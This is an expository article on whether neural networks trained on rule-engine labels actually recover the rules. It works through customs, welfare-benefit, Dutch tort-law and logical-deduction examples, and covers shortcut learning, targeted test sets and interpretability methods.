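# Can neural networks trained on rule-generated labels recover the underlying rules?

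## What it means for a network to recover a rule

A rule engine is software that computes its output from explicit, readable conditions or tables. Examples include a program that decides who qualifies for a pension, one that adds numbers digit by digit, and one that moves simulated planets by Newton's laws. A neural network is instead a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Someone can run a rule engine on many inputs, record its answers, and train a network on the records. Each recorded answer is a rule-generated label, meaning that the rules computed it rather than a person judging the case.

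A network trained on rule-generated labels may learn to give the rule's answer on every input, or only on inputs like its training examples. Researchers can check which with unusual precision because the rule engine supplies the correct answer for any input, a reference that photographs and medical scans lack. The difference matters in practice because an organisation may want a faster or smaller learned model to replace a rule engine that auditors have checked line by line. Most of the networks in this research learn a single task. A general-purpose AI model that writes and runs a program for the rule is a separate case, because the program computes the answers.

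### Training and testing

Training starts from pairs of an input x and a label y. The network, with weights θ, computes an output f(x; θ), and a loss function ℓ scores how far that output lies from the label. The aim is to lower the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The usual method is gradient descent. A computer calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the average, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The rule affects this process only through the labels.

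Before training, researchers usually set aside a random part of the examples. The network's share of correct answers on these held-out examples is called in-distribution accuracy, because each kind of input appears among them about as often as in training. If a rule covers only finitely many inputs, they can all be listed in a table, and the held-out part can be every entry not used for training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the training and test inputs then differ only in that some entries are missing from training, so a network that fits the training entries but fails on the others has not captured the rule behind the table. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs drawn in a different way, such as longer or rarer ones, to which the same rule still applies.

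A recurrent network, one of two designs common in this research, reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At step t it combines the new item xₜ with the previous memory hₜ₋₁ to produce a new memory hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). The function g is the same at every step, so the network accepts sequences of any length. The design looks well suited to adding two numbers digit by digit, because the memory has to hold only the carry, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use its memory that way.

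A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. Each position holds a list of numbers. In an attention step, each position computes weights for the others and takes a weighted average of their contents. A small network then transforms the result, and further layers repeat the process. Attention alone captures little about order, so designers usually add a code that marks each position. A transformer can also produce a sequence piece by piece, using its earlier output as input. Researchers use this to train it on worked steps, the intermediate results it writes before its answer.

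### A rule with two conditions

Under an invented customs rule, a parcel is subject to duty if its declared value exceeds 150 euros and it comes from outside the customs union. An engine that applies this rule labels 1,000 parcels for training. The table compares the engine's labels with those of a function that uses only the declared value.

| Declared value | Origin | Parcels in sample | Duty under the rule | Duty by value alone | Parcels on which the two agree |
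|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €150 | Outside | 180 | Yes | Yes | 180 |
| Above €150 | Inside | 20 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Up to €150 | Outside | 300 | No | No | 300 |
| Up to €150 | Inside | 500 | No | No | 500 |
| All parcels | | 1,000 | | | 980 |

The one-condition function is right on 980 of 1,000 parcels, or 98%, and would score about the same on held-out parcels from the same stream. But it wrongly charges every expensive parcel from inside the union. Its accuracy would fall to 75% on a set with 250 parcels of each kind, and to 50% on a set of expensive parcels split equally between the two origins, where origin alone decides the answer.

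A smaller sample may show no difference between the rule and the one-condition function. Expensive parcels from inside the union make up 2% of the stream, so the chance that 100 random parcels include none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none are included, both functions fit the sample equally well, and further training on the same 100 parcels can't show which is correct. The sample also doesn't determine the exact threshold. If the most expensive untaxed parcel from outside the union cost 148 euros and the cheapest taxed one cost 155, any threshold between the two fits.

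The number of functions that fit a sample grows quickly with the number of input fields. Ten yes-or-no fields allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. A sample that covers 1,000 of them leaves 24 without labels, so 2²⁴ functions, nearly 17 million, agree with every example.

A finite set of examples can fit more than one rule. Saul Kripke illustrated this problem in 1982 with "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence that the rule is addition rather than quus. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) reports a similar case in trained networks. The networks learned binary addition from sums of up to ten symbols and matched addition on those, but made errors on longer sums, more often in the higher digits. When training included sums of up to twenty symbols, these errors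 almost disappeared.

The training data alone don't determine which of the functions that fit them a network will learn. A learner's tendency to settle on some functions rather than others is called its inductive bias, and it depends partly on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined models for images, language and medical records that had equal held-out accuracy and differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. The models behaved differently on tests that went beyond held-out accuracy.

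Finite data can be enough to recover a rule if the learner's design rules out the alternatives. He and Wu prove this for learners whose next action depends only on things drawn from a fixed finite set, however long the input. For each task, there is some training length such that a learner that is correct up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold. They built networks on this principle, trained them to reverse strings of at most five symbols, and then enlarged their memory. The networks reversed strings of a million symbols without error. In the same study, an ordinary transformer learned to reverse strings of 40 symbols perfectly but was at chance by 50.

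### Shortcuts and other partial solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules, defined as any mappings from inputs to answers, into nested groups. The widest group contains every possible rule, including those that fail on the training examples. The next contains the rules that solve the training examples, some of which overfit and fail on held-out examples of the same kind. A narrower group solves the held-out examples too, but it includes shortcuts, which fail on out-of-distribution tests. Only the intended solution also passes those tests.

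The parcel example illustrates each level. "Never charge duty" is right on 82% of the sample but solves nothing. A lookup table of the 1,000 training parcels by tracking number, which returns "no duty" for any other number, scores 100% in training but about 82% on new parcels, so it overfits. Charging by value alone is a shortcut that scores about 98% on both training and new parcels. The intended solution is the rule that generated the labels.

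Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer went with shape. Location was a surface correlate, a property that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the rule tests. Size would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. They mention only in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the picture, could not have relied on location, though this shows that the choice of design can greatly affect what a network learns.

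For most image tasks, nobody can write down the intended solution, and the 2026 paper *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* still finds no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Rule-generated labels remove much of this difficulty because the intended solution is the text of the rule. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where the data leave the choice between predictors open from cases where the best-scoring predictor has to use a misleading cue. Their example of the second is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions, perhaps knowing things that the image did not show. If a network receives every field that the rule reads, the labels don't depend on hidden information like this. The rule then scores 100% on the training distribution, so a shortcut can match its score but not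 beat it.

Some partial solutions can be detected only by testing length generalization, which means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit, with all the worked steps written out. It was right 99.6% of the time on held-out expressions near the top of the training range. Accuracy was 79.0% when the worked steps were up to a quarter longer than the training limit, and 24.5% when they were a quarter to a half longer. Beyond twice the limit, it was around 10%, about the same as guessing a digit.

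Compositional generalization means answering correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, describe a test in which green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner is told the names of a green diamond, a purple diamond and a purple circle, and then has to name a green circle. The two purple objects show that shape does not matter, so the rule gives "dax". Overall similarity gives no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. In a version with points on a plane, neural networks fell between a purely rule-based model and a purely similarity-based one, and larger networks were closer to the similarity-based one.

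A tail failure is an error on inputs so rare in training that it barely lowers average accuracy. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by four, except that century years must be divisible by 400. A network that learned only "divisible by four" would be wrong on three years in every 400, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900, and would still have 99.25% accuracy.

### Four claims about a trained network

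"The network has learned the rule" can mean that the network matches the rule on the training distribution, or on every input to which the rule applies. It can also mean that the network's internal computation resembles the rule's procedure, or that a person can read the rule out of the network. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Held-out accuracy is strong evidence that a network matches the rule on the training distribution. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 random held-out cases, its error rate on that distribution is, with 95% confidence, below about 0.03%. Theory also gives reason to expect low error. Yang and colleagues restate a classical bound for an idealised learner that picks the shortest description consistent with n random examples. If the true rule takes k bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.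 For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7%. But it limits only the average error over the training distribution, so two predictors can both satisfy it and still disagree elsewhere.

Rule recovery is the stricter claim that a network gives the rule's answer on every input to which the rule applies. When there are few possible inputs, one can test them all. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, a 2026 study, tested small networks this way on functions of N yes-or-no inputs, and counted a function as learned only if a network got all 2ᴺ cases right. Many networks came close on a large share of the functions, but only a small fraction of the networks computed most of those functions exactly.

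When there are too many inputs to enumerate, a single error refutes recovery, but correct answers only make it more plausible. The choice of tests therefore matters more than their number. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: accuracy by subgroup, accuracy on a deliberately shifted distribution, and contrastive tests, which change one thing about an input and check the effect on the output. For the parcels, that would mean scoring each row of the table separately, making the rows equally common, and switching the origin of a single parcel. These tests are easy to run when an engine can label the test cases.

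Even complete recovery does not determine how the network computes its answers, because different algorithms can compute the same function. The customs engine might check the value first and look at the origin only if the value is high enough. A network might instead score one point for high value and one for foreign origin, and charge duty when the total exceeds 1.5. Another might in effect store the four rows of the table. All three agree on every parcel, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. A network could also follow the engine's steps but give wrong answers on long inputs because small numerical errors accumulate.

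Evidence about the procedure a network uses has to come from inside the network. In one method, the interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of selected units from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the corresponding intermediate value in the algorithm had changed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 30 recurrent networks that tracked whether a sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the odd-or-even value had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

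Interventions do not always single out one procedure either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the function perfectly by itself. They then used interventions to test two candidate algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to place them in the network. A modest claim, such as "these units carry the odd-or-even value", is therefore much easier to support than the claim that a network runs one particular algorithm.

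Extracting a rule from a network may not reveal the procedure the network uses to compute it. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on rows of binary cells in which each cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. Gray withheld direct training on one of the eight possible input patterns. The networks could still learn it indirectly, because a wrong value there spoils later predictions that do count in training, and some did. From two networks that got the withheld pattern entirely right, Gray extracted a formula that matched XOR. Gray notes that the formula shows what the networks compute, but that other circuits could compute the same thing.

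A readable rule can also be the wrong one, as "charge duty above 150 euros" would be, and it may not describe the network exactly. *NeuroRule*, a 2026 method, evolves readable rule sets to imitate trained networks. Its rule sets for clinical data were in most cases slightly less accurate than the network on familiar data and more accurate on unfamiliar data. The rule sets and the networks were evidently different functions, so someone who approves the extracted rules still has to measure how often the network agrees with them before approving the network.

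## A welfare-benefit rule and a rule of Dutch tort law

A network can miss more conditions in a six-condition rule than in the two-condition customs rule. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) asked whether neural networks could decide legal cases in areas where nobody has managed to state the rule. Because there is no way to check what a network has learned in such areas, Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit with six known conditions and trained networks as if the conditions were unknown.

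### The 1993 experiment

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
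5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and further than that if the patient is an out-patient.

The marriage and absence conditions each depend on one yes-or-no input. Age and distance are harder because the effect of each depends on another input. Sex matters only for applicants between 60 and 65, and a long journey counts against the applicant in one kind of case and in the applicant's favour in the other. The rule uses 12 inputs, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would mislead the networks.

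A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, it made 200 ineligible cases fail that condition and filled in their other values at random, so a case made to fail on marriage could also fail on age, capital or any other condition. Bench-Capon trained three networks on these cases, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the inputs and the output). On 2,000 new cases from the same program, the networks' accuracy was 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, respectively.

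Bench-Capon then built cases that satisfied every condition except possibly age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 for each sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 ("eligible") at every age, even for children. The three-layer network responded to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest accuracy. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

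### How four conditions can give 99% accuracy

Suppose a function applies the other four conditions perfectly but treats the age and distance conditions as always met. It is right on all 1,200 eligible cases and on the 800 ineligible cases that had to fail one of its four conditions. It can be wrong only on the 400 cases that had to fail on age or distance, and only when the applicant meets all four of the other conditions.

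Bench-Capon assumed that a random applicant satisfies any given condition half the time. The chance of satisfying all four is then (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, which gives 400/16 = 25 errors. The function classifies 2,375 of 2,400 cases correctly, or about 98.95%, very close to the networks' accuracy. By the same reasoning, a function that tests only one condition rejects 700 of the 1,200 ineligible cases. With two conditions it rejects 1,000, and with three it rejects 1,125.

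The estimate is probably too low. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* and gave the range of every input. Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records include at least four payments, and capital runs up to £10,000, so about 30% of random applicants are under the limit. The chance of satisfying all four conditions falls to 3/16 × 3/10 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 1.4%. The four-condition function then makes only five or six errors and scores about 99.8%, even though it completely ignores two of the six conditions.

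Bench-Capon also tested the networks on cases in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half of these cases were eligible, as in the training data, the four-condition function would have scored 83.3%. The networks scored lower, and their earlier scores were too high for them to have made many mistakes on eligible applicants. They must therefore also have accepted some applicants who failed one of those four conditions, which the arithmetic in the 1993 paper does not show.

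### Training on cases that fail one condition

For a second round of training, Bench-Capon used 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 that each failed only one condition. The three-layer network never got much above 80% on these harder cases. The other two networks scored 97.91% and 98.08% on test cases that failed only one condition, more than 20 points higher than after the first round.

Their treatment of age and distance also improved. The network whose age curve Bench-Capon plotted now accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50. Both ages are 15 years too low, but the five-year gap between the sexes is correct. The effect of distance was almost exactly right for in-patients, while out-patients qualified from about 40 miles instead of 50.

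The one-layer network scored 99.25% on the original held-out mixed-failure test after each round of training, although its behaviour on the age condition changed completely between the two.

Someone who doesn't know the conditions can't prepare cases that fail only one of them, so this remedy was of little use for the unknown rules that had prompted the study. Bench-Capon considered whether real claims might supply such cases. People tend to apply only when they have some chance of success, so those who are turned down may have failed only one or two conditions. But this argument depends on claimants understanding the rule, and Bench-Capon did not think it conclusive.

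### The 2021 replication

Steging and colleagues used current software and repeated each experiment 50 times with fresh data. They trained on both kinds of set, which they call type A (mixed-failure) and type B (single-failure), using sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases.

They also built test sets in which a single condition of the rule decides the answer. In the age set, every applicant satisfies the other five conditions, and the applicants cover every combination of sex and age, with age in five-year steps. The distance set does the same for distance and patient status. A network that always answered "eligible" would score 42.5% on the age set and 50% on the distance set.

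The table gives average accuracies for the network with one hidden layer. The second column gives the expected number of training cases that fail only on age, which is calculated from the published ranges and not reported in the study.

| Training set | Cases failing on age alone | Mixed-failure test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed-failure | 1 or 2 | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
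| 50,000 mixed-failure | about 29 | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 200 | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | about 4,170 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The second column largely explains the rest. Among 2,400 mixed-failure cases, only one or two show that age can disqualify an applicant who is otherwise eligible, so ignoring age adds almost nothing to a network's training error. Training on about 21 times as much data of the same kind raised accuracy on the age test by 8 points, while training on 2,400 cases chosen differently raised it by 34.

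At both training-set sizes, the network trained on mixed failures had higher held-out accuracy on the mixed-failure test than the one trained on single failures. Choosing between the two large-data networks by that accuracy would have meant picking the one that was right on 60% of the age cases over the one that was right on 98.5%.

Even the best of these networks did not recover the rule, since it still made errors on both targeted sets. The age set is also a fairly coarse test. Its ages go up in steps of five, so it can't distinguish a cut-off of 56 for women from the correct one of 60.

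Networks of this size can learn the age and distance conditions. Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only those two conditions and no irrelevant inputs. After training on 50,000 mixed-failure cases, all three networks scored at least 99.6% on age and 97.7% on distance. The simplification removed the irrelevant inputs and the other conditions together, so it doesn't show which of them had hindered learning. It also made informative cases much more common, since over 40% of ineligible applicants now fail on one condition alone.

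An earlier study, *The XAI paradox* by Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, also found that networks learn conditions much better separately than together. It used conditions on up to 18 yes-or-no inputs, such as parity, which holds when an odd number of inputs are true. Networks trained on one condition averaged at least 98% accuracy. When the rule combined two conditions, accuracy on ordinary test cases stayed above 99.6%, but most scores on the targeted sets were far lower. Decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of simple questions, showed the same pattern.

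The size of that drop is uncertain, because the networks' two parity scores, 15% and 31%, can't be ordinary accuracies. Half of each parity test set satisfies both conditions. So does half of the ordinary test set, on which the networks made almost no errors, so they should have scored at least about 50% on parity.

From the 2021 experiments, Steging and colleagues drew a testing method with three steps:

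1. Measure ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the rule to design a targeted test set for each element of interest.
3. Judge the network by its answers on those sets.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check each component of a program separately. The method works with any kind of learned model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It finds only the faults that someone thought to test for, and the paper doesn't give a general way to construct the test sets. When a rule engine generated the labels, the conditions in its rules are a starting point.

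### Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is fictional. For a real rule, Steging and colleagues took articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which state when someone must repair damage suffered by another person. There must be damage, and the person's act must have caused it. The act must also be unlawful and imputable to that person, and the norm it violated must protect against this kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause the person is answerable for under the law or common opinion.

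Ten yes-or-no inputs describe each case, and 112 of the 1,024 possible cases carry a duty to repair. When trained on all the cases, networks with one and two hidden layers reproduced the rule perfectly, and the three-layer network reached 99.76% accuracy. These results are little evidence of how well the networks generalize, since, as the paper points out, anyone who has every case could use a lookup table.

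The more informative experiment used 500 training cases, half with a duty to repair and half without. They included 362 (35.35%) of the 1,024 possible cases. Only 112 possible cases have a duty, and 362 is exactly 112 plus 250, so the networks apparently trained on every case with a duty, many of them repeated, and on 250 of the 912 without one. The test of generalization was therefore limited to cases without a duty. Accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.0% on a balanced test set and between 96.8% and 98.3% on all 1,024 cases.

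The targeted set for imputability has 128 cases. In 112 of them the act is imputable and there is a duty to repair. In the other 16 there is no duty, and the only reason is that the act is not imputable. (The formulas in these papers swap the names of imputability and unlawfulness, but the size of this set shows that it varies fault, law and common opinion.) The networks scored 91.22%, 94.38% and 91.45%, only about 4 to 7 percentage points above the 87.5% that always answering "duty" would give.

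Steging and colleagues report that the three-layer network wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, but their accuracy table does not support that figure. An accuracy of 91.45% on 128 cases means about 11 errors. Even if all 11 were among the 16 non-imputable cases, the error rate on those cases would be 68%. The corresponding rates for the networks with one and two hidden layers are 70% and 45%.

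The figure of 87.5% is the network's average output on these cases (0.875), not the share of wrong answers. That average is still too high for an error rate of 68%, because even if every wrong answer had an output of exactly 1 and every right answer an output just under 0.5, the average would be only 0.84. The results for unlawfulness also conflict. The average output on lawful acts was 0.018, which implies hardly any errors, but the accuracy table implies errors on about a fifth of them.

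The accuracy table is safer to rely on, because the three-layer network's scores on the balanced test and on the full list both correspond to about 32 wrong cases. According to that table, two of the three networks misjudged roughly two-thirds of the cases whose outcome depended on imputability, and the third misjudged just under half.

Imputability is a simple condition, satisfied if any one of three inputs is true. The problem again seems to be that it decides the answer in too few cases. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone, and a random 250 of the 912 would include four or five of them. That leaves 11 or 12 outside the training set, and the three-layer network made about 11 errors. If none of those errors were on training cases, the network got nearly all of the unseen cases wrong.

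### Other learners and later tests

Other methods have also missed parts of the benefit rule, though not the same parts as neural networks. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2023) reviews two decades of work on the same data. A program called HeRo searched for logical rules and found a highly accurate set that left out contributions. Another method let an expert explain why particular cases had come out wrong. After six explanations, it produced a highly accurate set of rules whose only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold. Which condition a method misses therefore depends partly on its inductive bias.

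Checking which inputs a network relies on is not a reliable way to find a condition it has neglected. Bench-Capon tried this in 1993 by training a network in reverse, from the outcome to the inputs. Most of the relevant inputs stood out, but two irrelevant ones ranked above sex. Distance and patient status hardly stood out, because an eligible applicant can have any value of either as long as the combination is right.

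Current tools do better but still miss some errors. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two of them, SHAP and LIME, to the replication networks. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide credit for an output among the inputs, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed-failure cases, SHAP exposed the problem: sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential inputs, and distance had about as much influence as noise. For the network trained on 50,000 such cases, patient type and distance both appeared influential, as they should, but the network was right on only 64% of the distance cases. It used the correct inputs in the wrong way, which a ranking of inputs can't reveal.

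In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) later tested general-purpose language models on generated puzzles about lying witnesses and found frequent errors. The models date from 2024 and had not been trained on labels from the rule, so the result has little bearing on rule recovery.

*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) is a closer successor. It uses cases generated under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had structured the article as 32 yes-or-no facts that determine five issues, all of which must hold for there to be a violation. The paper adds a fourth step to the testing method, retraining on cases that fail on only one issue.

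Scores in this study are correlations between the network's answers and the correct ones, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. After training on 5,000 ordinary cases, a network scored 99.49 on an ordinary test but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complex issues. Single-failure training raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08. It also raised the ordinary score to 99.90, whereas in the welfare replication it had lowered accuracy on ordinary cases.

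The benefit was largest for small training sets. It persisted when some facts in the training cases were missing, or when up to about 30% of them were wrong. This makes the remedy more plausible for real case files, although the researchers introduced these defects at random, and gaps and errors in real files probably follow patterns. The researchers concede that where experts can write out the whole structure, as they did here, that structure would outperform the networks and be easier to explain. This is a reason for caution about replacing a rule engine that already works.

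## Deduction from stated facts and rules

In the welfare and tort tasks, the rules stayed the same and only the facts changed from case to case. In a deduction task, each input contains its own rules and facts, and the network must predict whether a given statement follows from them. The rule to recover is therefore the general procedure for applying rules, which a program carries out to compute the labels.

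### The RuleTaker experiments

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, claimed that transformers can learn to deduce conclusions from facts and rules written in English. They generated sets of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, such as "Big people are rough", and trained RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, to label statements true or false. Any statement that did not follow counted as false. They called the trained networks RuleTakers.

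A problem's depth is the number of successive inferences in its shallowest proof. A network trained on depths up to 3 scored 99.3% on new problems of the same kind and 97.6% at depth 5. One trained on depths up to 2 scored 37.2% at depth 5. The networks trained on deeper problems also scored above 90% on most of a group of hand-written rule sets about birds and electrical circuits.

Other results from the same study fit less well with the idea that the network learned a general procedure. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that every proof of a true statement needed, the correct answer became "false", but the network changed its answer only 81% of the time. On the largest set of circuit rules, the network trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while one trained only on problems up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors came from one type of question that was very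 rare in training. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their networks emulate the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and left open whether this was reasoning.

### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined the claim in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a simpler class of problems called SimpleLogic. Every statement assigns a property to Alice, such as "Alice is kind", and the meanings of the words don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 properties and up to four times as many rules. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the depth is at most 6.

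Forward chaining solves any such problem. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose Alice is kind and tall, and there are four rules:

1. If kind, then calm.
2. If calm and tall, then brave.
3. If brave, then proud.
4. If proud and rich, then famous.

On the first pass only rule 1 applies, and it adds "calm". The second pass adds "brave" and the third adds "proud". Rule 4 never applies, because nothing establishes that Alice is rich. So "Alice is proud" is true at depth 3, and "Alice is famous" is false.

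Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa, can represent this procedure. For a BERT with n layers, there are weights that solve every SimpleLogic problem needing at most n − 2 steps. In their construction, the first layer puts each rule into a standard form with three conditions, filling any gaps with conditions that are always true. Each later layer performs one pass. Through attention, a condition receives a value of at least 0.8 if some fact or conclusion has established it, and at most 0.2 if not. From the three values a, b and c, the layer computes

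10 × [max(0, a + b + c − 2.3) − max(0, a + b + c − 2.4)]

If all three conditions hold, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. Otherwise, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. With weights set this way, the standard 12-layer BERT solves every problem up to depth 10.

### The same problems sampled in two ways

The theorem doesn't say whether training will find such weights. To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed a varied sample of problems. Picking uniformly from all possible problems would not provide one, because over 99.99% of them have 30 properties and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

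- Rule-priority sampling picks the facts, the rules and the statement to test at random, and then computes the answer by forward chaining.
- Label-priority sampling arranges the properties in layers, marks each one true or false at random, and then picks rules consistent with those marks.

They generated 560,000 problems by each method, with equal numbers at every depth, and set some aside for testing. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

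| Training sample | Test sample | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
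| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, a network trained on rule-priority problems was 95.5% accurate on problems of the same kind but 57.3% accurate on label-priority ones. At depth 2, a network trained on label-priority problems was 99.9% accurate on problems of that kind but 53.0% accurate on rule-priority ones. A network trained on both kinds did well on both, but failed on a modified label-priority sample that offered more alternative proofs.

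Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox because, they say, each training sample could in principle contain any SimpleLogic problem. But the published procedure for label-priority sampling can't produce every problem, because it gives each derived property at least one rule whose conditions all come from the layer directly below. It could never produce the four-rule example, because "brave" depends on one fact and one derived property. Rule-priority sampling can produce any problem, so the failure of the network trained on it is more informative.

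Even complete coverage does not guarantee recovery, because the cases that separate two rules may be too rare to appear in the training data, like the expensive parcels from inside the customs union. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which two functions of d yes-or-no inputs differ on a single combination of inputs. Any learner then needs on the order of 2ᵈ uniformly drawn examples to tell them apart.

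### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can make an unprovable statement provable, but it can never undo a proof. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have more true answers. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues expect this surface correlation in any sample not deliberately built to avoid it, because it follows from logic itself. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also carry information about the answer.

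To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, the researchers built a balanced rule-priority sample, in which about half the answers were true at each rule count up to 80. At depth 6, the network trained on the original sample scored 95.5% on that sample but 88.3% on the balanced one. On label-priority problems at the same depth, a network trained on the balanced sample scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the original network. The original network had evidently relied on the number of rules, or on something closely tied to it.

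Balancing several features together quickly requires generating far more problems. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is above one half, balancing keeps all the false problems and an equal number of true ones. This leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the problems, so the researchers have to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, and the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average number of conditions as well raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules too raises them to 99.1% and about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is infeasible because they can combine in countless ways.

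Editing problems is less wasteful than discarding them. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) paired each training problem with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer, for example by swapping one rule for another with the same conclusion. This only doubled the training set, and it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation with the number of rules that conclude the tested property fell less, from 0.486 to 0.131, and Vompa and Tammet warn that a transformer could still exploit subtler patterns. Their results weaken the argument about inefficiency but do not refute the broader claim.

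### What failure on another sample shows

Zhang and colleagues infer from these failures that BERT has not learned to reason. The inference is sound if learning the rule means recovering it, because forward chaining gives the right answer no matter how the problem was chosen. But the network may still have learned more than statistical features. The network trained on rule-priority problems correctly answered at least 99.3% of label-priority problems up to depth 2, and 96.0% at depth 3. A network that chained correctly for two or three steps and relied on statistical features beyond that would produce much the same pattern.

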